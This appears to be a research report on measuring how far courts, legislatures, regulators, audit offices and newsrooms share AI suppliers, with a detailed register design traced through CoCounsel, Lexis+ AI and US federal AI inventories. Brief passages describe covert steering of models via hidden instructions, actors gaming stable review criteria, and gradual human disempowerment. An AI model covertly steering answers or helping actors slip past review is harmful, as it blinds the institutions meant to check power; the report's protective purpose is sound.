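# Measuring how far courts, legislatures, regulators and the press depend on the same AI suppliers

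## Why shared AI suppliers matter to independent checks

Most democratic states divide the work of restraining power among several bodies. Courts hear disputes and can overturn official decisions. Legislatures make the law, vote the budget and question ministers. Regulators license, inspect and fine. Audit offices report whether officials spent public money lawfully and well. Government departments keep the records on which the others rely, and some restrain other departments, as a finance ministry does when it refuses a spending request. News organisations have no formal powers, but what they publish often prompts the other bodies to act. An accountability institution, or check, is any body that can examine, expose, block or reverse what the powerful do. In *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Sonia Katyal (2026) treats the separateness of such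 institutions as deliberately designed, listing it alongside checks and balances and judicial review.

Courts, legislatures, regulators and the press do much of their work by reading. Legislatures and courts cannot watch every administrative act, so, as *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) points out, they rely on rules, documentation and review that allow an official's decision to be followed and challenged. Many of these institutions have begun to use AI language models, which search, summarise and draft cheaply. Most of these models come from a handful of companies.

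Several checks protect better than one because an abuse has to get past all of them. Suppose three bodies each overlook a given kind of abuse one time in ten. If their lapses are independent, all three overlook the same abuse one time in a thousand. Now suppose they use the same tool to sift documents, and in two cases out of a hundred the tool fails to show the evidence to any of them. Each body can still miss one abuse in ten, so examining them one at a time would not reveal the change. But all three now overlook the same abuse slightly more than two times in a hundred, about twenty times as often as before.

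Engineers call this common-mode failure, in which one shared cause defeats several supposedly independent safeguards. It happened on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measure its attitude and movement, one active and the other running alongside as a spare. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two had identical hardware and software, and the software was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and some 37 seconds into the flight sequence a number related to horizontal velocity grew too large for the 16-bit format into which the software tried to convert it. The spare unit shut down, and the active unit shut down one 72-millisecond data cycle later for the same reason. The flight computer had no working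 unit to switch to, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

The Board traced the loss to the engineers' assumptions as well as to a software error. They had prepared for random hardware faults, which a second identical unit can guard against, but a second copy of a design error gives no protection. Testing led to thousands of corrections but missed the fault, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's own summary. Nuclear engineers have worried about the same problem since the 1970s. Under the principles in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018), an operator cannot lower the estimated potential for joint failure by showing that the spare equipment still works. Similarly, a court and a newspaper that both performed well last year may still share a weakness that nothing has yet triggered.

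A single supplier's error has already disrupted courts and newsrooms at the same time, although AI had no part in it. On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers running Microsoft Windows. Maryland closed all its courts to the public except for emergency matters (Maryland Judiciary, *Maryland courts closing to public due to worldwide Microsoft outage*, 2024) and scheduled their reopening for the following Monday (Maryland Judiciary, *Maryland courts reopen to public after Microsoft outage*, 2024). Several American television stations could not air their morning news, and Australia's public broadcaster was off the air for hours, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A faulty software update causes havoc worldwide for airlines, hospitals, and governments* (2024). The harm to accountability was probably slight, since the outage was short and some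 Australian presenters broadcast online from darkened offices. The more important point for anyone building a monitor is that the Maryland courts blamed Microsoft when the fault was in CrowdStrike's product, so a supplier list that stopped at the operating system would have missed the source.

### Four routes to joint failure

The simplest route is loss of service. An outage, a cyberattack or a bankruptcy stops the tool, and everyone who relies on it notices at once. The harm depends on substitutability, meaning how fully and how quickly staff or another supplier can take over the tool's work. It also depends on which part of the supply chain fails. An AI tool reaches a court through several layers: the product, its vendor, the underlying model, the model's developer, and the cloud company that hosts it. Two courts that buy from rival vendors can lose both tools when one cloud goes down.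 *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, reports that three companies hold 63 percent of the cloud market. On OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to many models, the largest model provider has 19 percent.

Unlike an outage, a withdrawal of access can affect one customer while the service keeps running for others. A company may close an account, retire a model or change its terms, and a government may order it to. The 2026 cut-offs of Anthropic's models are a recent example. In Britain, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) described dependence on overseas technology providers as a weakness that adversaries could exploit, and found the government "worryingly comfortable" with its reliance on a few large suppliers such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. A withdrawal can also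 single out a regulator that is causing trouble, and that possibility may make regulators more lenient with a company their own work depends on.

When the risk is that a government interrupts supply, a supplier's country can matter more than which company it is. The study of chokepoints scores the makers of leading models on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that reaches 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market. Measured by company, the score was about 490 in 2025. Measured by country, it was about 5,539 in 2026, up from 2,977 in 2023, because almost all the leading developers are American or Chinese. An institution could spread its contracts over six firms and still leave one government able to interrupt them all.

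Institutions can also fail together while all their AI tools are working. Imagine that a model misreads a statute and a department relies on that reading in a decision. The judge's research tool, which runs on the same model, confirms the reading, and a reporter who asks a chatbot whether the decision was lawful gets the same answer. Each answer looks like a second opinion, but they share a source. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which is about British financial firms, compares this to a monoculture, a landscape planted with a single crop, because one bias or flaw reaches every user at once. Financial regulators in the UK at least have a way to address this risk, the Critical Third Parties regime, which grew out of worries about many firms sharing a few cloud providers.

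Hedden and Raghavan (2026) dispute the analogy with crops, arguing in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that shared algorithms do less harm than critics suppose. Their main example is hiring. Because the number of jobs is fixed, ranking every firm's applicants with one algorithm may change who goes without work, but not how many people do. This defence does not apply well to accountability, because no quota guarantees that the next check will catch what the last one missed. Checks seem more like film awards, another of their examples, where every jury can honour the same actor and a common ranking would probably leave more people without an award. Hedden and Raghavan leave criminal justice to future work.

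Hedden and Raghavan also argue that different algorithms make the same mistakes, partly because developers train them on overlapping data, and that people who share a culture do too. If that is right, sharing a supplier adds less danger than it seems to, and moving to several suppliers removes less of it. Only tests of how often particular models go wrong on the same cases can show how much less. Hedden and Raghavan's simulations also show that a single system that pools many independent estimates can beat the separate estimates. This is an argument for sharing on grounds of accuracy, but a pooled system would still have one owner and could be switched off for everyone at once.

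The last route is deliberate steering. Someone with control over a model, or over the hidden instructions a vendor adds to it, can change what it tells users, such as which precedents come up first, which allegation sounds doubtful, or which line of an account seems unremarkable. That person might be an owner, an employee, an intruder, or an official pressuring the company. One version of this danger doesn't require the supplier's help. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* warns that the stable criteria and repeatable checks that make AI usable in public administration also give later political actors a fixed boundary to study, so they can learn which actions will pass review. This argument is based on incentives, not on any recorded case.

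The four routes call for different measurements, largely because different people notice them.

| Route | Who notices | What a monitor has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of service | Everyone, at once | Vendors, models and clouds in common; how long each job could go on without the tool; past outages |
| Withdrawal of access | The institution cut off | Ownership and country of each supplier; contract terms on notice and termination; time needed to switch |
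| The same error in many places | Possibly nobody | How often different models are wrong on the same cases; how often staff go back to the original documents |
| Deliberate steering | Nobody, if the steering is skilful | Who can alter the model or its instructions; logs of changes; fixed test questions, repeated over time and across suppliers |

Reducing one kind of shared dependence may not reduce another, so a single "independence score" would hide the difference between them. If a court and an audit office each run a copy of the same downloadable model on their own machines, no outage or cancelled account will take both down, but they will share every error in the model. If they instead use different models on the same cloud, one outage could take both down, but they won't share every model error.

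### Use, dependence, concentration and overlap

AI dependence is the degree to which an institution could not do a given job to its usual standard if a particular AI supplier were unavailable or wrong. Counts of licences or logins measure use, which can differ greatly from dependence. A newsroom in which everyone asks a chatbot for headline ideas uses it daily but would barely miss it. A small regulator that runs one tool once a month, to pick out the fifty complaints worth reading from twenty thousand, may be unable to do without it. Dependence can also grow while use stays flat, as staff who once did the work leave or lose the skill. A lack of alternatives makes dependence worse. Microsoft has won over £1 billion of UK public-sector AI contracts since 2018, nearly three times as much as the next supplier, according to *Fault Lines* (2026), and one interviewee in that study described councils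 as "sort of at the mercy of vendors".

Using AI can make an independent check stronger. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that American courts and Congress could question an AI system about an agency's decision and cheaply obtain the expertise to judge whether the agency acted correctly. A monitor would therefore be wrong to count every such use as damage. But overseers with no expertise of their own, who gain the most from AI, also depend on it the most. If the agency drafted its decision with the same model, the overseer is using that model to check its own output.

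Concentration is how far an institution, or a group of them, depends on few suppliers. Overlap is how far two or more institutions depend on the same suppliers. Suppose a court gets all its AI services from company A and an audit office gets all of its from company B. Each institution is as concentrated as possible, and they have no overlap. If each then splits its work evenly between A and B, each is more diversified on its own, but a failure at either company affects both. Institutions that diversify separately can therefore increase their overlap, while a measure of concentration within each institution will show an improvement.

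Market-wide figures are a poor substitute for either quantity because they vary by layer, as the cloud and model shares above show, and by task. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to buy or build a language model, reproduces index scores for different kinds of use and lists legal work among the areas dominated by a few commercial providers. That is a reason to look closely at courts, but it does not show which courts rely on which provider, or for what.

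Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need human labour and judgment. AI could remove that need, and people could gradually lose control of institutions without any sudden takeover. They respond to the objection that these systems keep one another in check by arguing that all of them face the same incentives to hand work to AI. On that account, the incentives are a common cause that a wide choice of suppliers would not remove. They call for indicators of AI's role in legal processes and policy formation, and for early warning of feedback between systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a possible end state in which formal authority remains after effective influence has gone.

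### What exists so far

As of December 2026, no published measure covers courts, legislatures, regulators, audit offices, departments and the press together. The closest in scale is *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which links about 9,700 organisations using more than 13,000 documents. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues started with 36 developers of large models, searched the web month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract who supplies, funds or partners with whom. The map includes public bodies, but its coverage is densest around the big developers, and private deals don't appear in public documents. If the map shows no link between a parliament and a vendor, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

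Company disclosures often leave out the names of AI suppliers. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) counted the AI vendors that companies name in their annual reports. Microsoft was named most often in 2025, in 98 reports, followed by Google with 47, Amazon with 42 and OpenAI with 38. Only 29.2 percent of the reports that mentioned AI named any vendor, and 65 reports referred to an outside provider without naming it.

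*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) rates AI producers on how much the people they affect can shape the producers' decisions. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes tracking how power shifts among groups in and around the AI industry. Neither index measures which public institutions would be in trouble if a given producer failed.

Government spending records contain part of the answer, but the data are poorly organised. Joe Hill, of the think tank Re:State, told the Commons committee that British public spending on digital technology "is not particularly comprehensively mapped". He said officials had tried to map it in detail, but each attempt took so long that they were unwilling to repeat it every year.

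## Drawing up the register: institutions, tasks and layers

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024), banks and insurers in the European Union must keep a register of their contracts for digital services, the suppliers behind them and the work that depends on them. Supervisors use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the whole financial sector. Courts, parliaments and newspapers have no comparable record. A monitor of accountability institutions can use much of the same design, although it will often have to collect the information from outside the institutions.

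The table starts with one row for each institution and task. Its columns hold the five layers: product, vendor, model, developer and cloud host. Two of the Commission's rules are worth copying. The first allows only one value in each cell, so a court that uses two products for legal research gets two rows for that task. The second gives each supplier a rank, with 1 for the company that signed the contract, 2 for that company's own supplier, and so on. Ranks matter because an AI supply chain can have more links than the table has columns.

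### Choosing institutions and tasks

Every accountability institution belongs in the register, but how finely to divide each one is less obvious. In 2025 the Administrative Office of the US Courts awarded a research contract covering the Supreme Court and all circuit, district and bankruptcy courts, according to Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Precision with CoCounsel, Practical Law, and CoCounsel* (2025). But judges set different rules for their own chambers. Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* describes a survey in which about a fifth of responding judges formally prohibited AI and a third permitted it. The buyer is usually the best unit, because a cancelled contract or a faulty product affects everyone the contract covers. Differences between chambers can go into a column for share of work.

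The same contract covers federal public defenders, who need their own rows because they challenge the government's case against their clients. If a judge and a defender search with the same tool, both may miss the same precedent.

The monitor can decide which tasks to include by asking what would happen if the tool gave a wrong answer and nobody noticed. A task belongs in the register if such an error could let an abuse go unexamined or an unlawful decision stand.

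| Institution | Tasks that bear on accountability |
|---|---|
| Court | Legal research; summarising evidence and filings; drafting orders and judgments |
| Legislature | Research for hearings and inquiries; analysis of bills and budgets |
| Regulator | Choosing which complaints to pursue; planning inspections; drafting enforcement decisions |
| Audit office | Selecting transactions to check; drafting reports |
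| Government department | Keeping and searching records; reviewing other departments' spending requests |
| News organisation | Searching large sets of documents; transcribing interviews; checking facts |

Back-office work such as payroll and room booking fails this test, but a fault in some back-office systems can still stop the important tasks. In 2024, a fault in security software closed the Maryland courts. The register should list a back-office system as "supporting" if accountability work would stop without it, and can leave out the rest.

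Vendors' sales material is an easy way to find tasks that an outsider might overlook. Thomson Reuters sells CoCounsel, its AI assistant for lawyers, to courts for drafting orders, reviewing motions and preparing memos. Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal — August 2026 Releases* (2026) describes a version for judges that can also check whether a claim is too late under the statute of limitations and put briefs from people without lawyers into a standard form. These two tasks should have separate rows in the register. A wrong answer about the time limit could end a case before anyone considers its merits, and a litigant without a lawyer has nobody to notice if the standard version drops an argument. Sales material shows only what a court could do with the product, so the share of work stays "unknown" until someone asks the court.

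### Weighting the rows

Without weights, a tool that one clerk is trying out counts as much as one a whole court relies on. Head counts are the easiest weight to obtain, but they give large institutions too much influence over the result. The Thomson Reuters contract has options for more than 25,000 people. An audit office with 300 staff would count for very little beside it, though it may be the only body that examines a ministry's accounts. Licence counts also overstate use, since far fewer judges in the Northwestern survey used AI every week than had ever used it. Spending is no better as a weight when a vendor bundles AI into a subscription that the court would buy anyway.

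Share of work, the fraction of a task for which staff use the tool, is a closer measure of dependence. A monitor also has to account for importance, since otherwise every task counts equally. A workable method gives each institution a total weight of 1, divides it among tasks by importance, and then splits each task's weight in proportion to share of work.

Suppose a panel gives legal research half of a court's weight. Staff do 40 percent of their research with AI, three-quarters of it in CoCounsel and the rest in Protégé, LexisNexis's rival assistant. CoCounsel's research row gets 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.15, and Protégé's gets 0.05. The remaining 0.30 goes to a row for research without AI. The table needs that row because without it, a court that does one percent of its research with a single AI tool would look as dependent as a court that does all of its research with that tool.

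The panel should decide how important each task is before it sees any supplier's name. The monitor should also publish a version of its results with all tasks weighted equally, so that readers can see how much the panel's judgement affects them.

### The fields

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Institution and task | A shared number for all rows about the same pair |
| Type | Accountability or supporting |
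| Product | Exact name and edition, with any setting that changes the model |
| Vendor | Registered company, its ultimate parent and country |
| Model | Name and version, or "unknown" |
| Base model | The model from which the developer trained this one, if any |
| Developer | Company, ultimate parent and country |
| Cloud host | Company and region |
| Link | "Alternative" if another row could take over the work; "required" if the work stops without this one |
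| Weight | Share of work and importance, in separate columns |
| Longest tolerable wait | Hours or days before delay does real harm |
| Substitutability | 0 to 3, with the name of the substitute |
| Source | Document, its date, the date of the last check and a saved copy |
| Evidence grade | A to D, for each layer |

The Commission requires official identification codes for suppliers, so that an analyst doesn't treat "Azure" and "Microsoft Corporation" as two companies. It also requires the code of each supplier's ultimate parent. The parent code is also useful here because Thomson Reuters supplies the courts and owns the Reuters news agency, which belongs in the register as an institution.

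It is better not to copy the Commission's convention for missing recovery targets. Firms state how many hours they can allow for restoring each function, and a firm that has set no target enters 0. Anyone who averages that column will count a missing answer as instant recovery. Missing answers should be recorded in words, such as "unknown" or the Commission's own "assessment not performed", which appears elsewhere in the same template.

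The "link" field shows whether a second model is a backup or an added risk. Suppose two models are each unavailable for one hour in a hundred, at unrelated times. If either can do the task alone, the task stops for about one hour in ten thousand. If the task needs both, it stops for about two hours in a hundred. A register that listed only the two suppliers would have the same entry in both cases.

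Each layer in a row gets its own evidence grade, because the vendor is often certain when the model is doubtful. The institution's own contract annex, settings or logs get an A. A dated legal or technical document from the vendor about the exact product gets a B. Press releases, interviews and news reports get a C, and inferences from an older edition or a sister product get a D.

### A scale for substitutability

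The Commission's register has four grades of substitutability: not substitutable, highly complex, medium complexity and easily substitutable. The instructions for that field set no time limits, so two firms could grade the same situation differently. Tying the grade to the longest acceptable wait for each task makes it easier to check. A bail decision may be able to wait a few hours, and an annual audit several weeks.

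| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | Staff can switch the same day to something they already have and know how to use |
| 2 | Staff can switch before the longest tolerable wait runs out, with some loss of speed or quality |
| 1 | Staff can switch, but only after the wait has run out |
| 0 | Nobody has identified a replacement |

Whoever fills in the score should name the replacement, confirm that the institution has a licence for it or staff free to do the work, and estimate the switching time. A court can get better evidence than an estimate by switching the tool off for a day and seeing which work falls behind. The Commission also asks for the reason behind a low score, such as a lack of real alternatives in a market with few providers, which helps show whether the institution can fix the problem.

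Each layer needs its own score. The US federal courts have a second research supplier in LexisNexis, whose seven-year contract lets the judiciary turn on Lexis+ AI for all judges and staff. If Thomson Reuters' service failed, a court where staff already use Lexis+ AI would score 3, and one that had to turn it on and train people might score 2. Losing Anthropic could affect both products, because LexisNexis (2026) lists it among the companies that process data for Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel also uses Anthropic's models. Lexis+ AI might keep running on the other model providers LexisNexis lists, but the court would need LexisNexis to confirm that.

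A high score is no protection against error. Staff can't switch away from a wrong answer that they believe.

### From product name to model

Vendors disclose more about their products than about the models inside them, so tracing a model usually takes several documents. The best public starting point is often the vendor's subprocessor list, which names the other companies that handle customers' data. Thomson Reuters (2025) listed OpenAI and Google as model providers for CoCounsel Core, an edition of its AI assistant, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft as cloud providers. The previous list (Thomson Reuters, 2024) named the same four companies without their roles, so a reader could not tell whether Google supplied the model, the servers or both.

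These lists have to be read product by product. LexisNexis's September 2026 list includes Anthropic for the Protégé version of Nexis+, its news research service, but not for the Protégé version of Tolley+, its tax service. A single entry for "LexisNexis" would therefore be wrong for one of these products.

Subprocessor lists also leave out companies that never handle customers' data. A vendor can download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, and run a modified copy itself. The original developer handles none of the data, so it has no reason to be listed. A monitor needs the technical report on the model to identify that developer.

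Some answers are in documents that outsiders can't read. Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Core Overview* states that this edition is hosted in Google Cloud, but customers must accept confidentiality terms to open the detailed documents. A court that is a customer can ask for them. The IARDC, which regulates lawyers in Illinois, advises them to find out which model a legal tool uses, and expects reputable vendors to disclose it before a customer signs. A court can also use a contract annex to require the vendor to list every model and version, identify the developer and cloud for each feature, and give advance notice of changes. Government transparency records can supply a product or vendor name, but the monitor usually still has to take these later steps.

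### One court's tool, layer by layer

A clerk at a US federal trial court might use CoCounsel Legal, the current edition for lawyers, to research a point of law and to extract facts from several hundred exhibits. These tasks need separate rows in the register, even though the clerk does both in one product.

| Layer | Legal research | Reviewing the exhibits |
|---|---|---|
| Product | CoCounsel Legal (D) | CoCounsel Legal, Tabular Analysis feature (D) |
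| Vendor | Thomson Reuters (C) | Thomson Reuters (C) |
| Model | Probably Claude, version unknown (C) | Thomson by default (C) |
| Base model | None known | Alibaba's Qwen3.5, by way of Snowdon (B) |
| Developer | Probably Anthropic (C) | Thomson Reuters (B) |
| Cloud host | Unknown; Google Cloud for CoCounsel Core (D) | Unknown; Google Cloud for CoCounsel Core (D) |

The product gets only a D because Thomson Reuters announced the courts' contract in April 2025, before it released the current edition, the rebuilt CoCounsel Legal, in August 2026. Only the judiciary can confirm which edition a given court has, and its answer would raise the grade to A.

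For research, Thomson Reuters (2026) said in March that Anthropic's Claude supplied the reasoning at the foundation of the new edition. By August the company had built the finished product on Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a software kit for programs that plan and carry out work in several steps (Thomson Reuters, 2026). The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* reports that Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, said CoCounsel still relied mostly on Claude. However, the common questions on Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel* page mention only OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. The company had named all three families earlier in the year, according to TechIntelPro's *Thomson Reuters CoCounsel Reaches 1 Million Users Globally*. The product page may be out of date, or it may describe the wider CoCounsel range, which includes tax and audit tools. The register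 should keep both statements with their dates, but "Probably Claude" is the better entry because the evidence for it concerns this edition.

The default model for the exhibits is Thomson, which Thomson Reuters trained itself. Its origin has to be pieced together from several sources. The launch announcement (Thomson Reuters, 2026) mentioned "a strong open-source foundation" without naming it. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) identified the starting point as Snowdon, a model from a laboratory that the company founded jointly with Imperial College London. Hron told Business Insider that Snowdon was adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. *Thomson*, the technical report by Chen, Parker and colleagues, gave the exact versions as Qwen3.5-397B for the large model and Qwen3.6-35B for the small one. A monitor who read only the announcement would have recorded Thomson Reuters as the only source.

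The base model matters little for loss of service, because Alibaba cannot switch off a copy that Thomson Reuters already holds, but it may matter for shared errors. Chen and colleagues retrained all of the model's parameters, and its score on their test of political neutrality rose from 51.5 percent for the original Qwen to 97.3 percent. But they had no control over the data on which Alibaba trained the original. Testing could show whether Thomson still makes Qwen's mistakes on legal questions, and the base-model field identifies the two models to compare. The base may also connect rival vendors. Harvey, which sells another assistant in the judges' survey, trained its own model on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, The Next Web reports.

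The exhibit row may also need a second entry for Anthropic. Thomson reads the documents, but the whole product is built on Anthropic's software kit. If the review feature can't run without that kit, Anthropic is a "required" link even when none of its models reads an exhibit.

### Products that use several models

A product can use several models because the vendor assigns them to different features, a customer changes a setting, or software chooses one for each request. Thomson Reuters calls CoCounsel Legal "multi-model by design" and uses its own model, Thomson, where it thinks that model has an advantage. SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026) reports that administrators can replace Thomson with another model in Tabular Analysis. Two courts with the same licence may therefore depend on different developers. Having several models doesn't guarantee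 a backup. If Claude became unavailable, the Thomson model used for document review would help with legal research only if the company had prepared it for that job.

When the split between models is unknown, dividing the weight equally can mislead. For files that users upload to Lexis+ with Protégé, LexisNexis lists five companies that provide AI functions: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Giving each company 20 percent would make the product look evenly spread across suppliers even if one of them handled nearly every request. The register should instead give each company a range from 0 to 100 percent, so that later calculations can use both ends. Evidence can narrow the range. For example, if Hron's "mostly" refers to the volume of work, Anthropic's share of CoCounsel is above half.

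The model behind a product can also change without a clerk who uses it noticing. Kardos-Nyheim writes that his team has changed the model underneath Thomson many times and will do so again. A vendor that buys access to another company's model may not notice a change either. Chen and colleagues, who compared Thomson with closed models through their owners' services, could not rule out that those owners redirected requests or added hidden instructions. The model cell therefore records what the vendor believes it is using on a given date, and only audits of the tool can check that belief.

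The same model may also reach an institution by two routes. When Thomson Reuters added AI research to its Westlaw database in 2023, it used GPT-4 both through Microsoft's Azure cloud and directly from OpenAI, according to LawNext's *Major Thomson Reuters News* (2023). That arrangement needs two rows in the register, with the same model and developer but different routes. The service might survive an Azure outage if the vendor can move all its traffic to the direct route, but an error in GPT-4 would affect both routes.

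Supplier lists can make such an arrangement look like two models. For Vincent AI, another product in the judges' survey, Clio lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock as AI processors. Amazon uses Bedrock to sell access to other developers' models, including Anthropic's, so Amazon and Anthropic might be two routes to one model. The route can also depend on location. Harvey's *Subprocessor List* (2026) places Anthropic's own processing in the United States, while Amazon and Google, which both resell Anthropic's models, also serve the European Union, Switzerland and Australia. An Irish court and an American one could therefore use the same model in the same product through different companies.

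### How the register goes wrong

Product names often lead to double counting. The Northwestern researchers asked judges about CoCounsel and Westlaw's Deep Research as separate tools, but CoCounsel Legal now draws on Deep Research, so one piece of work could produce two positive answers. A lawyer can also use CoCounsel inside Anthropic's Claude application, through a connection Thomson Reuters (2026) announced in May. That session involves two products and two vendors, and Anthropic may appear as vendor, developer and maker of the software kit. The shared number for each institution and task lets an analyst count the work once and each company once per layer.

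Sources can also be counted twice. The IARDC's guide quotes Thomson Reuters' statement about GPT and Gemini as an example of good disclosure. Someone who found the guide and the product page separately might treat them as two confirmations, although both contain the same company statement. Each source entry should record where the claim originated.

Entries in the register go out of date at different speeds. Contracts last for years, but in 2026 Thomson Reuters announced major changes to CoCounsel's models or connections in March, May and August. A sensible rule would change model cells to "unknown" after three months and vendor cells after a year, unless someone renews them. Ownership also changes. The judges' survey attributes Vincent AI to vLex, a legal research company that Clio has bought, so a parent field filled in before the sale would now be wrong.

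The most common mistake may be to enter a brand as a model. The Northwestern announcement lists ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity as large language models, but all three are products, and Copilot and Perplexity have used models from more than one developer. Thomson Reuters' *Meet Thomson* page clearly distinguishes the product, CoCounsel, from Thomson, a model that powers some of its features. If a court reports only that it uses "Copilot", the product cell should read "Copilot" and the model cell "unknown". Entering "OpenAI" in the model cell because Copilot has often used its models would record a guess as data, and might show an overlap with other institutions that doesn't exist.

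## Government inventories, transparency registers and information requests

Some governments publish lists of the AI their agencies use. These are the easiest source of product and vendor names, although they mostly cover departments and leave out courts, legislatures and newsrooms. The largest list is from the United States, where federal agencies report their uses of AI each year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management. OMB combines the reports in one public file. The 2025 file has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, and 102 of the entries involve a version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

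Published totals for federal AI use vary by source. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) and AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* both count 41 agencies, but growth figures differ. Government Executive reports growth of 105 percent from a 2024 total of 1,757, while Brookings reports 69 percent, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* describes how several agencies also altered their lists around April 2026, when a deadline for managing the risks of AI fell due. A monitor should download OMB's file, save a dated copy and count the entries itself.

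### What the US file contains

Each inventory entry describes one use case, a specific purpose for which an agency uses AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every field an agency may have to fill in. These fields only partly match the columns of a dependence register.

| Register column | Nearest field in the US file |
|---|---|
| Institution | Agency, and bureau or component |
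| Task | Name of the use, the problem it should solve, and its outputs |
| Product | None, though the name of the use often includes it |
| Vendor | One combined question: did the agency buy or build the system, and from whom? |
| Model, base model and developer | None, though the description of training data may give a clue |
| Cloud host | None, though the name of the security-approved system may give a clue |
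| Share of work | None |
| Substitutability | None; for high-impact uses only, a question about a fail-safe |
| Date | Stage of development and start date |

Unlike earlier forms, the 2025 form also has no field for each use's contract number, which would have led straight to the spending records. It has a prompt for the vendor's name instead, according to FEDmanager's *OMB Issuing Updated Guidance on AI Use Cases*.

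Some government bodies never appear in the file. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit an inventory, and other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research. The legal definition of "agency" that OMB uses covers independent regulators but excludes Congress, the courts, the Federal Election Commission and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Agencies may also withhold entries from the public when the law allows, though OMB forbids doing so to hide errors or avoid embarrassment. AI Analytics counts 24 withheld entries.

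Many entries describe tools that nobody depends on yet. Only 1,040 are in full operation, while 1,479 are still in development or purchase, 440 are pilots, 314 are retired, and 338 have no recognised stage. To measure present dependence, the monitor should keep the deployed entries, list the pilots separately, and treat the entries without a stage as unknown.

Comparisons between years are unreliable. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425, which a spokeswoman told FedScoop was due to fuller reporting, with no major change in use. Entries can also disappear between years. FedScoop reported that the FBI's use of Amazon's image-analysis tool Rekognition was in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 list. Some agencies don't keep a permanent number for each use, so Brookings had to match entries across years by agency and name. Some early inventories also lacked required information.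 GAO audited those of 23 civilian agencies and recommended that 15 update theirs to include it.

### Finding regulators and inspectors general

Independent regulators are easy to find because they have their own entry in the agency column. Watchdogs inside departments appear only in the bureau column, often as an abbreviation. A search for "inspector general" will miss the Justice Department's, listed as "OIG", and a search for "court" will miss the immigration courts, listed as "EOIR". The monitor therefore has to read every distinct bureau name once and mark the ones that examine, adjudicate or enforce.

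AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* makes this easier for part of the file by reproducing every entry that an agency classed as "high-impact" and wrote something in the vendor field for. It also publishes a checksum, a short code computed from the contents of OMB's file, so others can confirm they have the same version. Six of the bodies it covers do work that is relevant to accountability.

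| Body | Reported use | Vendor as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department inspector general | Index of licence-plate readings | Thomson Reuters |
| National Credit Union Administration | Models of stress tests, mortgage securities and commercial property | Moody's Analytics; Andrew Davidson & Co.; CoStar |
| Environmental Protection Agency, enforcement office | A tool for the hazardous-waste law | University of Chicago Energy and Environment Lab |
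| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | Removing personal information | Amazon |
| Immigration courts | Background searches | TransUnion |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | Scoring a writing test | Personnel Decisions Research Institutes |

The use in the last row doesn't meet the register's test for tasks because the agency filed it under human resources. The credit union regulator's three models do meet the test, since a wrong estimate of losses could mean that a failing lender isn't examined.

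Thomson Reuters, one of the vendors in the list, also supplies opposing sides in federal court. The office that supports US attorneys, the federal government's prosecutors, reports a pilot of the company's CoCounsel, which federal courts and public defenders can already use under the contract of April 2025. If the pilot becomes routine, prosecutors, defenders and judges could all do their research in the same product. The inspector general's licence-plate index also comes from Thomson Reuters but is a different kind of service, so it adds overlap at the vendor layer and probably none at the model layer.

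A search limited to high-impact entries can miss relevant tools. Agencies apply that label when AI is the "principal basis" for a decision, and a tool that picks which files an investigator reads may not qualify even though it determines what the investigator can find. Brookings identified 32 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 and downgraded in 2025. Nine were law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the 32 included tools that sort threats for FBI field offices. The label "Presumed High-Impact, but Not High-impact" applies to 110 entries, and AI Analytics warns that a search for "high-impact" will wrongly include them all.

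### Cleaning the vendor names

Agencies type vendor names by hand, so one company can appear under several spellings. The table compares two counts of the high-impact entries that AI Analytics lists. The first includes only entries whose vendor field contains just the company's name, and the second comes from reading every entry.

| Company | Exact matches | After reading | What an exact search misses |
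|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 5 | 9 | "NEC (algorithm only)", "NEC (Nippon Electric Company)", and two longer descriptions |
| Microsoft | 3 | 5 | "Microsoft / OpenAI", twice |
| Axon | 3 | 5 | "Axon Enterprise, Inc.", twice |
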